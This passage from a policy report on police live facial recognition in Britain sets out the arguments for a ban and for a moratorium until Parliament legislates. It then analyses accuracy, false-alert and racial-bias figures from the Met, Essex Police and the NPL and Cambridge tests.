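Both versions of the case also assume that the rules will restrain the police. The government says its planned law will allow LFR only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area, a condition they could meet at almost any time on a street as busy as Oxford Street. Webster has seen practice differ between forces, and says the government has not yet explained how it will measure necessity and proportionality or whether the new watchdog will have enough resources.

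## The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban think facial recognition is too dangerous to allow under any rules. The philosopher Evan Selinger and the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog made an early version of this argument in 2018 in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. They called the technology "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented". Big Brother Watch makes a similar case in Britain, as do the digital-rights groups Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Fight for the Future in the United States.

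Some arguments for a ban depend on the software making mistakes and would weaken as it improved, but others would apply even if it made none.

### If the software makes mistakes

Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition in March 2026 because of concerns about accuracy and bias. Big Brother Watch (2026) said the force had by then scanned 2.5 million people, apparently without ever testing the system.

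*The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) cites the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for robbery in front of his wife and young daughters and held for almost 30 hours. His arrest followed a retrospective search, so a ban on live use alone would not have prevented it. But a live error could be worse. The paper quotes the researcher Clare Garvie, who imagines a body camera wrongly flagging someone as a threat when the officer has an instant to decide whether to draw a gun.

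Mistakes like these are a good reason to fix the software, or to suspend its use until it is fixed. They could justify a permanent ban only if no fix were possible. If Rowley's figures are right, such mistakes already look rare in London.

People who support a ban because of the software's errors may change their minds as the errors fall. Campaigners have anticipated this problem. When the EFF began campaigning for local bans in 2019, its campaign page relied mostly on error rates, according to Biometric Update's *EFF launches campaign for local bans on government use of facial recognition*. But the page also said that face surveillance had to stop even if the software became equally accurate for everyone.

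Selinger and Hartzog think better accuracy could make things worse, because people in power would want to use the technology more often. Rowley already cites the Met's low error count to defend its cameras.

### If the software is perfect

British police generally can't make people identify themselves without suspecting them of something. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) argues that LFR reverses this principle by checking the identity of everyone who walks past.

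An officer who checks someone's papers learns who she is, while an LFR system establishes only that she doesn't closely match anyone on the watchlist. It is more like a checkpoint where officers compare every face with a book of wanted people without asking for names. Many people would still object to such a checkpoint on an ordinary high street, even if it caused no delay and the officers made no mistakes. They would be objecting to the check itself, and accuracy tests can't show whether that objection is justified.

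Another argument concerns anonymity in public. Selinger and Hartzog use "obscurity" to mean the protection people have when it is hard to find out about them. A stranger may see a woman walk into a clinic, but he probably doesn't know her name, and nobody can memorise enough faces to identify everyone who goes in. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), which they wrote with Johanna Gunawan, borrows an idea from the legal scholar Harry Surden to explain why this protection is fragile. Legislators never needed to protect obscurity because the limits of human memory already did, so when software removes those limits, people lose the protection without any change in the law.

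Kaplan (2023) argues in *To be a face in the crowd* that footage from ordinary security cameras is mostly anonymous, but that facial recognition lets an operator combine one person's appearances into a detailed profile.

This argument applies only partly to the vans in London. The Met's system doesn't identify people who are not on the watchlist or link their visits. Everyone would lose their anonymity if the watchlist covered the whole population, or if the police kept every face template, so for most passers-by the argument is about what LFR could become. People on the watchlist, including registered offenders who are free to be in the area, have already lost their anonymity near the cameras.

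Perfect enforcement might also be bad in itself. Upworthy Science's *The Case for an Outright Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* asks whether the American gay rights movement could have formed if the government had been able to use facial recognition everywhere while homosexuality was a crime. People often need to break an unjust law, or at least meet others who do, before they can get it changed. The example assumes cameras almost everywhere and a government determined to use them, so it counts against a national network more than against a van used to look for a murderer. Supporters of a ban also argue that fear of being recognised keeps people away from protests.

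The EFF stresses that people can't leave their faces at home, or replace them like a stolen password. In arguing against government use, it cites the theft of about 184,000 travellers' face images from a contractor to the US border agency. The risk of theft is a strong objection to storing large numbers of photographs, but a weaker one to a system that deletes almost every template immediately. Deletion doesn't solve the problem that people can't leave their faces at home. Someone who doesn't want her phone to reveal her movements can leave it behind, but hiding her face may attract attention.

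The last of these arguments is that a future government could use an LFR network to target different people by changing its watchlist, without installing new cameras. Robert Williams has said that even if the technology became accurate, he wouldn't want police coming for his daughters because a camera had recorded them at a protest. Police in Moscow have already used the technology to go after people recorded at protests.

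Governments also have many photographs to compare faces against. Selinger and Hartzog report that the FBI could search about 640 million, including driving-licence and passport pictures. Big Brother Watch fears that Britain's planned digital ID would create a similar resource covering the whole population.

A ban would slow down a government willing to abuse LFR. The government could repeal the ban, but it would still have to buy software and train staff before it could start. It is unclear how long that would take, since Britain already has ordinary cameras in most town centres and software is easier to add than cameras.

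### Why supporters of a ban don't trust rules

*Privacy Nicks* argues that strict rules would probably fail, though most people who accept these dangers would try them before a ban. A "nick" is a use of technology that exposes people slightly more but carries little immediate risk of harm. A "chop" is a large, sudden loss of privacy, such as when Clearview AI gave police a searchable database of about three billion images taken from the internet.

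Lawmakers and judges sometimes act against large expansions of surveillance, but they usually ignore small ones because each seems too minor to matter. People then get used to the new level of surveillance. American privacy law often depends on what people can reasonably expect, so legal protection shrinks as their expectations of privacy fall. The next expansion then looks small compared with the last one, and the process repeats.

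Falling costs help facial recognition spread. Suppose a town installs security cameras under a policy that rules out facial recognition, and some residents support the cameras only because of that policy. Years later, the software is a cheap add-on. Because the town has already paid for the cameras, the upgrade looks like a bargain and opponents struggle to stop it. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan think Americans would probably have rejected the cameras and the software if someone had proposed them together.

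They know that this is a slippery-slope argument and that such arguments are often fallacious. They say that theirs is a prediction, and that a good prediction has to identify what pushes society down the slope and explain why nobody will stop it in time.

The Met's plans to extend its use of fixed cameras from Croydon to the rest of London fit the prediction fairly well. Each step, from vans to lampposts and from one high street to the next, could seem small.

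The slippery slope seems real, but other evidence fits it less well. The University of Reading found that trust in how police use the technology fell, even though most people were comfortable with watchlist searches. Trust should have held up if people were simply getting used to the technology. Resistance also sometimes reverses the technology's spread. In August 2026, two gay bars in San Francisco paused their use of face-scanning devices at the door after hundreds of artists joined a boycott, according to Fight for the Future (2026).

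It is also hard to see how a public too used to surveillance to defend strict rules would pass a ban and keep it. The best answer is probably that a total ban is easier to enforce, because anyone can tell that a police LFR van is breaking it, while judging whether a watchlist is "proportionate" takes access to the list and considerable expertise.

In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, Selinger and Hartzog also reject consent as a solution. They argue that individuals can't understand the risks well enough to agree to them, and that individual decisions don't protect the anonymity people share. Their argument matters more for a stadium that asks fans to enrol than for police using a van, who don't ask anyone.

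They would not make exceptions for emergencies either, because they expect people who get used to the exceptions to accept routine use. The most serious drawback of this position is that it rules out even Gikay's example of a search for a missing child. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future accepts that drawback in BuzzFeed News' *Don't Regulate Facial Recognition. Ban It*, comparing the technology to nuclear and biological weapons and saying that the threat far outweighs any benefit. But Greer doesn't estimate how likely the worst outcomes are, and someone who thinks they are unlikely could reasonably support using the technology to find the child.

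### Fingerprints, DNA and number plates

Critics reply that the same reasoning would have justified banning fingerprinting, DNA databases and number-plate cameras. Police could expand their use of each in small steps, and each could help an oppressive government. Yet democracies use all three, and few people want to abolish them.

Supporters of a ban answer that faces differ from other biometrics. Selinger and Hartzog point out in a 2019 newspaper essay, republished by Almendron, that fingerprints require contact and DNA requires a sample, whereas a camera can capture faces from far away. It can also capture a whole crowd at once, without anyone noticing. They add in a 2020 paper that the FBI had 145 million fingerprint records and far more photographs to search.

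Live facial recognition differs clearly from fingerprinting. Police don't take prints from everyone who walks down Oxford Street, and would struggle to do so in secret. The contrast with DNA is weaker, because people leave DNA on cups and door handles, and it can reveal their relatives. The practical difference is that collecting and testing DNA from a crowd would be slow and expensive.

Big Brother Watch also objects that specific laws govern police use of DNA and fingerprints in Britain, but none governs facial recognition. The complaint is fair, but it supports passing a similar law at least as much as it supports a ban.

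Number-plate cameras are the hardest case for supporters of a ban to answer. They read every passing plate from a distance, whether or not the driver is suspected of anything, and check it against a list, much as LFR does with faces. British police can also keep the readings for up to a year, so in that respect the cameras are more intrusive than an LFR van. Supporters of a ban can point to real differences, though only of degree: drivers can leave their cars at home, and a plate identifies a vehicle, so it can't be used to follow the driver into a clinic or a mosque.

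*Privacy Nicks* lists number-plate cameras as another technology that is becoming normal, and doesn't defend them. This is consistent, but it means that the slippery slope argument alone can't justify banning facial recognition while leaving number-plate cameras in place. The case for treating them differently depends on how much worse it is to track faces than cars.

Some opponents of surveillance think a ban on facial recognition is too narrow. In an essay republished by NCRC, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that a ban would achieve little if surveillance systems switched to identifying people by their phones. Selinger and Hartzog reply that legislators often write rules for a single technology, such as cars or medical devices, and that facial recognition will be everywhere by the time courts settle the general questions. They are right that a narrow law can be worth having, but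 a ban would preserve less anonymity if systems could still identify people by their phones.

### What each group wants to ban

People who call for "a ban" want different laws. Privacy International, in *Toward Regulation*, calls for a ban on live use in public places, whoever operates the system. According to *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, New York's Ban the Scan coalition, whose steering committee includes Amnesty International, supports state bills covering police, landlords, schools and businesses open to the public. Fight for the Future, in *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026), supports a ban on use by immigration agents, state and city governments, police and businesses open to the public.

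| Group | Live use by police | Retrospective use by police | Private businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selinger and Hartzog | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Fight for the Future | Ban | Ban | Ban in places open to the public |
| Ban the Scan | Ban | Ban | Ban in places open to the public and in rented housing |
| EFF | Ban | Ban | Allow with written consent |
| Big Brother Watch | Ban, with EU law as the minimum | Allow in strictly defined cases | Include in the same law |
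| Privacy International | Ban in public places | Regulate | Ban live use in public places |

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European civil-liberties groups, petitioned the European Commission in 2021 to end indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted biometric surveillance by public authorities and companies. Its demand would leave room for some targeted searches. The EU's data-protection watchdogs called for a broad ban in public spaces the same year.

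Big Brother Watch similarly wants Parliament to prohibit LFR explicitly, but says the law should at least match the EU's AI Act, which lets police use LFR for some serious crimes and to find missing people. If Parliament adopted only that minimum, the result would be close to the narrow permission Liberty describes as its fallback.

A ban on live use alone would still let police run the kind of search that led to Robert Williams's arrest. If a ban covered only police, a private operator could do the scanning and pass on the alerts, as a non-profit did in New Orleans. EFF's *Model bill banning govt use of face surveillance* (2019) is meant to close that loophole by barring government bodies from using any information obtained from a face surveillance system and by keeping evidence gathered in breach of the ban out of court.

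The EFF still opposes a ban on private use, noting that people unlock their phones with their faces and that researchers exposed racial bias in the software by experimenting with it. When Portland, Oregon, banned use by both government and businesses open to the public, the EFF supported only the ban on government use. It would instead require a shop to get written consent from each person before scanning them. That rule would be strict in practice, because a shop could hardly get consent from everyone who walks in, especially the shoplifters it is looking for.

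## The case for a moratorium until there is a law

Someone can support a pause on LFR without having decided whether police should ever use it. They need only think that Parliament should answer that question before police put cameras on more streets. Some supporters of a pause expect to accept LFR once the law is ready, while others hope it never comes back.

### Who wants a pause

The most detailed British proposal is in *The Ryder Review* (2022), a legal review by the barrister Matthew Ryder for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. Nearly everyone who gave him evidence thought the law on biometrics was not fit for purpose. He recommended suspending LFR in public until Britain had both a statute on biometrics and a legally binding code of practice for LFR. The institute's own *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies* called for a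 wider moratorium on "one-to-many" identification in public services, which seems to cover retrospective searches too.

In June 2026, after the Met announced its fixed cameras for central London, Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, said the force should stop using LFR until a dedicated law was in place, according to Foot.

Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked governments in 2021 to suspend remote biometric recognition in public spaces. She wanted the suspension to last at least until authorities could show that they met privacy standards and that the systems had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. Her office's later guidance, which Liberty quotes in its response to the Home Office, tells police not to identify people remotely at protests, and it sets no such conditions.

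It is unclear whether Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants a pause or a ban. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), she told the Met to stop using LFR immediately and asked for a law limiting it to the most serious and urgent crimes, but she also wrote that the line should be drawn at not using it. Her press release, *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (London Assembly, 2026), called for a pause. Journalists also blur the two. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, described an open letter from thirty groups as a call for a ban, though the groups had asked police and companies to put their plans on hold.

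### Parliament or the police

People who want a moratorium think police forces should not set the limits of their own powers, so elected legislators should decide whether police may scan crowds. Elected bodies have asked for a say since the early trials. In February 2018 a London Assembly committee asked the mayor to consider suspending LFR until there was a clear legal framework. A House of Commons committee also said police should not use it without legislation. Newham council in east London passed a motion against its use in January 2023, and Garbett says the Met has used it there 31 times since. The mayor told her that deployment is an operational decision for the police.

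The Met did not have to make a financial case to elected politicians either. When Garbett asked for the business case, the mayor said there had never been one, probably because the spending did not count as new investment.

The Met's watchlists show how much discretion it has. Its policy is to tailor each list to the deployment's purpose and location. Yet Liberty found that every list in 2025 contained between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with almost no variation across London. The Met may have good reasons for this, since wanted people travel around the city. But Parliament might prefer shorter lists or exclude children. Garbett cites figures showing that the lists included an average of 105 people under 18.

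The government responds that data-protection, equality and human-rights law already governs LFR. Police use also has some legal and democratic backing, since the High Court has upheld the Met's policy and the London Assembly has voted to support it. But the court ruled on whether the policy was lawful, not whether it was wise, and the Assembly voted ten years after the first trial at the Notting Hill Carnival.

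### How police practice can shape the law

Ryder uses the history of DNA in Britain to argue that police practice can end up determining the law. In 1998 police kept a DNA sample from a man accused of burglary, although the law required them to destroy it after his acquittal. They later used it to identify him as the attacker in a rape case, and a court convicted him. As a direct result, Parliament changed the law in 2001 to let police keep DNA and fingerprints almost indefinitely.

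Within a few years Britain had the world's largest DNA database. It included children and people who had never been charged, and young Black men were heavily over-represented. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the system in 2008, and Parliament passed new limits in 2012, more than a decade after a single persuasive success had led to the original law.

LFR already has many such successes, and the number of deployments is growing quickly. Garbett counted six Met deployments in 2022, 23 in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025. The force scanned more than 1.7 million faces in the first four months of 2026, more than half its total for all of 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Will Scotland be the first nation to pass primary legislation* (2026). An MP who wants to ban LFR would now have to explain why police should give up vans and cameras that lead to more than a thousand arrests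 a year.

The government's consultation did little to keep open the question of whether police should use live facial recognition. When it began in December 2025, the government promised to "ramp up" use, and the following month ministers announced 40 new vans. Liberty objected that the consultation never asked whether police should use the technology at all. In PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), academics who study AI in policing asked ministers to reassure the public that wider use was not a foregone conclusion. The Home Office's *Options assessment* gives some reason for their concern. Officials wrote that the existing patchwork of laws might not give police enough confidence to use the technology "at greater scale". A clearer law could therefore lead to more scanning.

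The DNA example also shows a weakness in the case for a pause. Parliament made the mistake in 2001, so a moratorium that lasted only until there was a law would have ended with that mistake. A pause gives Parliament a freer choice, but it can't ensure a good one. Supporters of a pause therefore need to say what the law should contain.

### What a pause would cost

A pause would be easy to end, since police could park a van on a busy street the next day and start scanning again. Removing an established network would be harder, because forces would have trained staff, signed contracts and come to rely on the arrests. That difference is a reason for Parliament to wait if it is unsure whether LFR does more good than harm.

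Removing a network is difficult mostly for political reasons. Police already switch off the Croydon cameras between operations, and Essex Police paused its use of LFR altogether. But stopping a national programme would probably take more political effort than delaying one.

Some harms from a pause can't be undone, however. If a wanted man whom police would have caught with LFR attacks someone during the pause, restarting the system later does not help the victim. The people arrested in Croydon included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. At the Met's 2025 rate, each month of a pause would mean about 95 fewer arrests through LFR, though police would catch some of those people by other means.

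Supporters of a pause can reply that few of the people arrested fit the examples ministers prefer. Garbett found that theft and related offences were the most common reason for arrest, followed by breaches of court orders and similar conditions. The Met's annual report listed no terrorism arrests. Officers told Garbett in 2026 that the force's watchlists included no missing people, which weakens the argument about missing children, at least in London. She also found that in 2025 the Met stopped 925 people after LFR alerts and took no further action against them, and a pause would have prevented those stops.

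This reply weakens the objection to a pause but doesn't remove it, because a small number of the arrests are for very serious crimes. A pause could make an exception for named suspects in such cases, with a judge's approval. That would keep much of the benefit, though police would still need cameras and trained staff. It would also be much like the narrow permission that Liberty proposes.

### Conditions for restarting

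People who want a moratorium disagree about what should end it. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Briefing #2*, by Owen, Ruths and colleagues, sets out conditions for lifting a proposed Canadian moratorium on public-sector use. It calls for accurate and unbiased software, rules on data governance, measures to hold operators accountable, privacy protections and assessments of the effects on society. All the conditions must be met at the same time, so the moratorium would continue if the software passed its accuracy and bias tests but data protection was still inadequate.

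Ryder's test is much simpler. He also recommended a national ethics board and a properly resourced regulator, but the suspension would end once the statute and the LFR code were in place. The ethics board would only advise, and a public authority could ignore its advice if it published its reasons before the deployment.

The table compares these conditions with what the Home Office proposed in November 2026. Liberty's entry combines Hart's call for a pause with the more detailed rules the group requested in February.

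| Proposal | New statute | Independent testing | Authoriser outside the police | Regulator with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryder | Required, with a binding LFR code | Not a condition | Not a condition | Recommended, but not a condition |
| Liberty | Required | Regulator should keep out tools that fail its standards | Wanted for every live deployment, with a short delay allowed in emergencies | Wanted, with powers to ensure compliance |
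| Garbett | Wanted, for the most serious and urgent crimes only | Wants police to publish bias assessments | Not among her recommendations | Not among her recommendations |
| Owen and colleagues | Stronger existing laws and new policies | Accuracy and bias conditions | Not specified | Accountability measures, not specified further |
| Home Office, November 2026 | Promised | Promised, for bias | Not in the announcement | Promised, with court injunctions in extreme cases |

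If Parliament passed the government's plan and the promised code took effect, they would largely meet Ryder's conditions for police use. Liberty would get a statute and a regulator, but the government hasn't promised in its announcement that anyone outside the police will approve deployments. Liberty and Garbett also both want LFR limited to serious crimes, and the announcement includes no such limit. Garbett wants to ban private use, while the government plans a code for businesses.

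So far these are mostly promises. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner pointed out on 17 November that the bill had yet to reach Parliament, and asked who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable and which safeguards would be in the statute rather than the code. Independent testing is further along, since the Home Office says the software in its government-funded vans has already been tested this way. But there is still no statute, so the argument for suspending LFR until there is one still applies.

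Supporters of regulated use want some of the same safeguards. Gikay, for example, favours independent authorisation for some deployments and a regulator that can enforce the rules. He disagrees with Ryder mainly about whether police should keep scanning while Parliament works on those rules.

### An end date or a condition

In 2020, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software for one year, while Microsoft said it would not sell such software to US police until there was a national law.

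With a fixed end date, police know how long they will go without the technology, but a government that already likes it can wait for the date to pass. A moratorium that lasts until there is a law gives ministers a reason to legislate. The Conservative Party promised in its 2019 manifesto to let police use new biometric technology "within a strict legal framework". It won that election, but Britain still has no specific statute. Police could use LFR anyway, so ministers could easily put off legislating.

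The same history shows the risk of pausing LFR until a law is passed. If Parliament had suspended it on those terms in 2019, the suspension might now be in its seventh year, perhaps because ministers were busy with other things rather than because anyone had decided that LFR was too dangerous.

Some conditions are also harder to verify than others. Anyone can check whether a statute exists, but whether software has "significant" discriminatory effects depends on where the person judging it sets the limit. Owen and colleagues' approach makes sense because good accuracy doesn't make up for poor data protection, but it also allows one disputed condition to keep the whole moratorium in place. It would probably be best to write the conditions into law, name a body to judge them, and set a date by which Parliament must vote on whether to continue the moratorium.

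### Whether a pause concedes too much

Supporters of a ban may worry that asking for conditions implies that LFR will be acceptable once they are met. Amnesty International avoids that implication by saying that facial recognition "should have no place" in Scotland, according to Holyrood's *'No place in Scotland' for live facial recognition, charity warns police force*. A new law could also make LFR seem more legitimate and, if the Home Office is right about police confidence, lead to wider use.

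Many campaigners have decided to negotiate over a law despite their objections to the technology. In Big Brother Watch's *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* (2026), civil-liberties groups set out the "minimum, necessary" protections for any law that permits facial recognition, but note that many of them think its risks are unacceptable in many contexts. A pause would at least stop the scanning while those groups argued for something stricter. It would also prevent their opponents from citing a growing number of arrests.

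Scotland has no formal moratorium, but it gives some idea of what happens when police wait. In 2020 a Scottish Parliament sub-committee found "no justifiable basis" for the police to invest in LFR, according to Big Brother Watch. Police Scotland has not bought or tested it since, the Scottish Police Authority says. But its chief officers told the authority in August 2025 that they had decided to move ahead with future use, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Police Scotland confirms intentions on future use of Live Facial Recognition* (2025).

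The commissioner, Brian Plastow, wants primary legislation before any deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026), the Scottish government intends to ensure that police use is lawful before it starts. That is a weaker commitment, because ministers could decide that existing law is enough. A detailed business case is not due until 2027, with a public consultation to follow, so the Scottish Parliament still has time to legislate before the police buy any cameras.

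## How often it picks out the wrong person, and who that is

The Met's LFR system raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, and ten of them were false, according to POST. That is about 0.5% of alerts. POST gives the false-positive rate as 0.0003% because it divides those ten false alerts by all the faces the cameras scanned, more than three million.

Both figures are right, but they measure different risks. About 1 in 330,000 faces scanned triggered a false alert, which estimates a shopper's chance of being wrongly flagged when she walks past a van. For an officer deciding whether to stop someone after an alert, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that were false, about 1 in 200. Neither figure measures how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, or how many people police identified correctly but stopped for no purpose. The 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests, so more than half did not end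 in an arrest.

Older software produced a high share of false alerts. Around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police's system raised 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong. Tony Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that University of Essex researchers later studied six of the Met's trials and found that only eight of 42 matches were correct. The Met, which had commissioned the research, attacked the findings.

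Those numbers still appear in arguments about LFR, but they are out of date. Mansfield notes that earlier versions of the Met's software found about 72% of listed people and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 1,000, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. The version he tested in 2022 found 89% and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000, with a watchlist of 10,000. Allowing for the longer list, the false alert rate fell roughly twentyfold.

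### Three tests

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has tested two products on the same street footage. In July and August 2022, about 400 actors, extras and police cadets joined the crowds at five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most walked past the cameras about ten times, which gave the laboratory roughly 4,000 walks to analyse.

Staff later replayed the video against a list of about 180,000 custody photographs. No police force uses a list that long, but the test needed one because a normal list would have produced too few false alerts to measure. The laboratory left the participants' own photographs off the list when measuring false alerts and included them when measuring correct matches.

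Mansfield's 2023 report covers NEC's NeoFace V4, which the Met and South Wales Police use. The National Physical Laboratory repeated the evaluation for Corsight's Apollo 4, which Essex Police use in their vans, and published the results in March 2026. Police scientists can therefore compare the two products on identical crowds.

In February 2025, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the Essex system by having 188 actors walk past police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford. At Essex's threshold of 55, the system correctly identified only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

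| Test | Software and threshold | Participants | Listed people found | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPL, 2023 | NEC, 0.6 | 405 | 89% | 12 false alerts, from seven people |
| NPL, 2026 | Corsight, 55 | 401 | 89% | 7 false alerts, from three people |
| Cambridge, 2025 | Corsight, 55 | 188 | 50.7% | Six people misidentified in the whole study |

The laboratory's headline false alert rate for Corsight is 0.017%, or one passer-by in 5,700, with a watchlist of 18,000. This rate is less precise than it looks. The results for each group imply that a single Black woman triggered five of the seven false alerts, on half of her ten walks, and that two men triggered one each. Without her, the rate would have been less than a third as high.

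Mansfield says it is not uncommon for a few people to be more prone to false matches than others. One of his participants falsely matched five different people in the custody photographs. The risk for most passers-by is therefore lower than the average, but the few whose faces the software tends to match with someone on the list could trigger an alert each time they walk past.

### Why the system missed half the people in Chelmsford

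Nobody seems to have fully explained why the same product found 89% of people in one test and about half in the other. Essex's independent data ethics committee advised the force to bring the two research teams together and ask them why, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

The NPL's test used real crowds, streets and cameras, but the conditions were easier for the software than they would be in ordinary policing. Staff photographed the participants on the day of their walks, in even light and facing the camera, whereas a force may have only an old custody photograph or a snapshot from a missing person's family. Participants were also told to walk through the zone of recognition and not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera. All five days were bright and sunny, while the Cambridge team worked in February.

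In the NEC test, the laboratory also adjusted the face-detection settings after seeing the first results, which raised the share of listed people found from 85% to 89%. Police can adjust their cameras too, but they can't scan the same crowd again under the same conditions.

Crowding made a large difference. On the busiest day of the NEC test, the system found 91% of participants taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. With Corsight's software, results ranged from 84% on one Oxford Street day to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. Even the lowest of these rates was much better than Chelmsford's, so weather and crowds may not fully explain the gap. Corsight told Essex that it had improved its algorithm after the Cambridge results, so the two teams may also have tested different versions.

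Essex's own records offer limited support for the lower figure. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, reports that the force replayed footage from an October 2024 deployment in Southend with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. The live system had correctly flagged four people. The replay flagged four more who appeared to be on the watchlist, though staff could not be certain. The live system therefore seems to have missed at least half of the listed people who passed that day. Eight people is a small sample, but a force would be unwise to tell the public that its cameras catch nine in ten wanted people.

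### What the rates mean for a crowd of 100,000

Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras and 20 of them are on a watchlist of 18,000. The other 99,980 each have a 0.017% chance of triggering a false alert, which makes about 17 false alerts. The number of correct alerts depends on the share of listed people the system finds, and different tests give different estimates of that share.

| | If the system finds 89% | If the system finds 50.7% |
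|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 18 | 10 |
| Listed people missed | 2 | 10 |
| False alerts | 17 | 17 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 49% | 63% |

Because so few people in the crowd are wanted, a system that wrongly flags only one innocent passer-by in 5,700 could still be wrong in half or more of its alerts. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

The Met does much better than this example, partly because more listed people pass its cameras. Its figures imply about 60 correct alerts for every 100,000 faces. If there were also 17 false alerts, about a fifth of all alerts would be wrong, but only one in 200 of the Met's alerts is.

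The rest of the difference must come from the false alert rate itself. At Mansfield's rate of 0.017% for a list of 10,000, the Met's three million scans would have produced more than 500 false alerts, but the force reported ten. The threshold may explain much of this. POST gives it as 0.6, and the NEC software produced no false alerts in Mansfield's test at 0.64, so a slightly stricter setting would predict far fewer false alerts.

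### The pause in Essex and the missing false alerts

The same puzzle arises in Essex, where the police have published enough data to examine it. Between August 2024 and August 2025, their vans scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments. Jennings, the officer who authorises the deployments, lists 350 positive alerts and four false ones.

The first false alert, in Southend, came from a thumbnail-sized photograph on the watchlist. The other three fell within nine days in August 2025:

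- On 18 August, staff had uploaded an image of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected.
- On 23 August, the image was of reasonable quality and the score was 55.19, barely above the threshold. The two people looked very alike.
- On 26 August, the image was a large file showing a missing child from the side. The score was 75.46, and again the two people looked very alike.

Essex stopped using LFR that day, but the public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office. Jennings links the decision to both these alerts and the Cambridge findings on bias. Essex Police's paper on its threshold mentions only the Cambridge study.

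On its website, Essex Police blames poor-quality images for all four mistakes. This explanation is convincing for the two tiny files but less convincing for the other two. The score of 75.46 is the most worrying detail, because the NPL saw no false alerts above 61 in its test. A stricter threshold would have protected the person whom police mistook for the missing child only if it had been so strict that the system also missed most wanted people.

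During the pause, the force raised the system's minimum face size for comparison from 50 to 60 pixels and began rejecting watchlist pictures with faces less than 100 pixels wide. It kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. By the end of July it had scanned another 353,000 faces, which led to 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false matches. These figures come from a Corsight announcement, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

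At a rate of 0.017%, 353,000 scans should have produced about 60 false alerts. The length of the watchlist explains most of the discrepancy. The 0.017% rate is based on a watchlist of 18,000 images, but the lists for the 16 deployments shown on the Essex website contain about 2,200 on average. The expected number of false alerts falls in proportion, to about seven.

Zero false alerts is still surprisingly low if the expected number is seven, and a few months of luck don't explain it. The same calculation predicts nearly 50 false alerts in the year before the pause, when the force recorded four. Even after the correction for length, the laboratory's rate seems to be about ten times too high for Essex.

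The woman with five false alerts may be part of the reason. The laboratory's list was half female and one-third Black by design, so it contained about 30,000 pictures of Black women. An ordinary watchlist probably contains far fewer, so she would have fewer lookalikes on it. The new image-quality rules should also have helped after the restart.

The way Essex counts mistakes may matter too, because an alert counts as false only if an operator or officer rejects the match. In the 16 deployments on the website, the system raised 145 alerts and officers made 119 interventions. The force counts the other 26 alerts as correct, although no approach was recorded. Operators may well have been right about them, and the people may have disappeared into the crowd. But if even a few were wrong, the true number of false alerts would be closer to the prediction. One deployment also lists an "incorrect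 intervention" but zero incorrect alerts, without an explanation.

The force's public description of the risk is also muddled. Its website puts the chance of a false alert at less than 0.2%, "equating to" fewer than one in 57,000, but 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% figure is for the laboratory's list of 180,000, and the one in 57,000 figure is for a list of 1,800. The same page gives the total scanned before the pause as 108,000 faces, while Jennings gives more than 2.5 million. Jennings's figure is far more plausible, since the force scanned 39,401 faces in a single day in Southend.

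The Essex record is good evidence that false alerts are rare with short watchlists. It can't show how reliably the system spots wanted people, because missing someone doesn't trigger an alert.

### When false alerts fall on one group

LFR may wrongly flag innocent people from one racial group more often than others, or it may be better at recognising wanted people from one group. Reducing one of these disparities can increase the other.

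At loose thresholds, both products wrongly flag Black people more often. When Mansfield set the NEC software's threshold to 0.56, 22 of the 33 participants who triggered false alerts were Black, although Black participants made only 29% of the walks past the cameras. With Corsight's software at a threshold of 40 and the list of 180,000, Black women triggered a false alert on about 10% of their walks and white women on 0.24%.

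At the settings police say they use, the NPL found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between groups, but it could have missed one. At a setting of 55, Corsight's software wrongly flagged three people: two Black people and one Asian man. Three people are too few to reveal a difference unless it is very large.

Mistakes outside the NPL's tests were also few, and they too fell disproportionately on Black people. The Met's annual report recorded that eight of its ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that four of the six people misidentified in Chelmsford were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. If race made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

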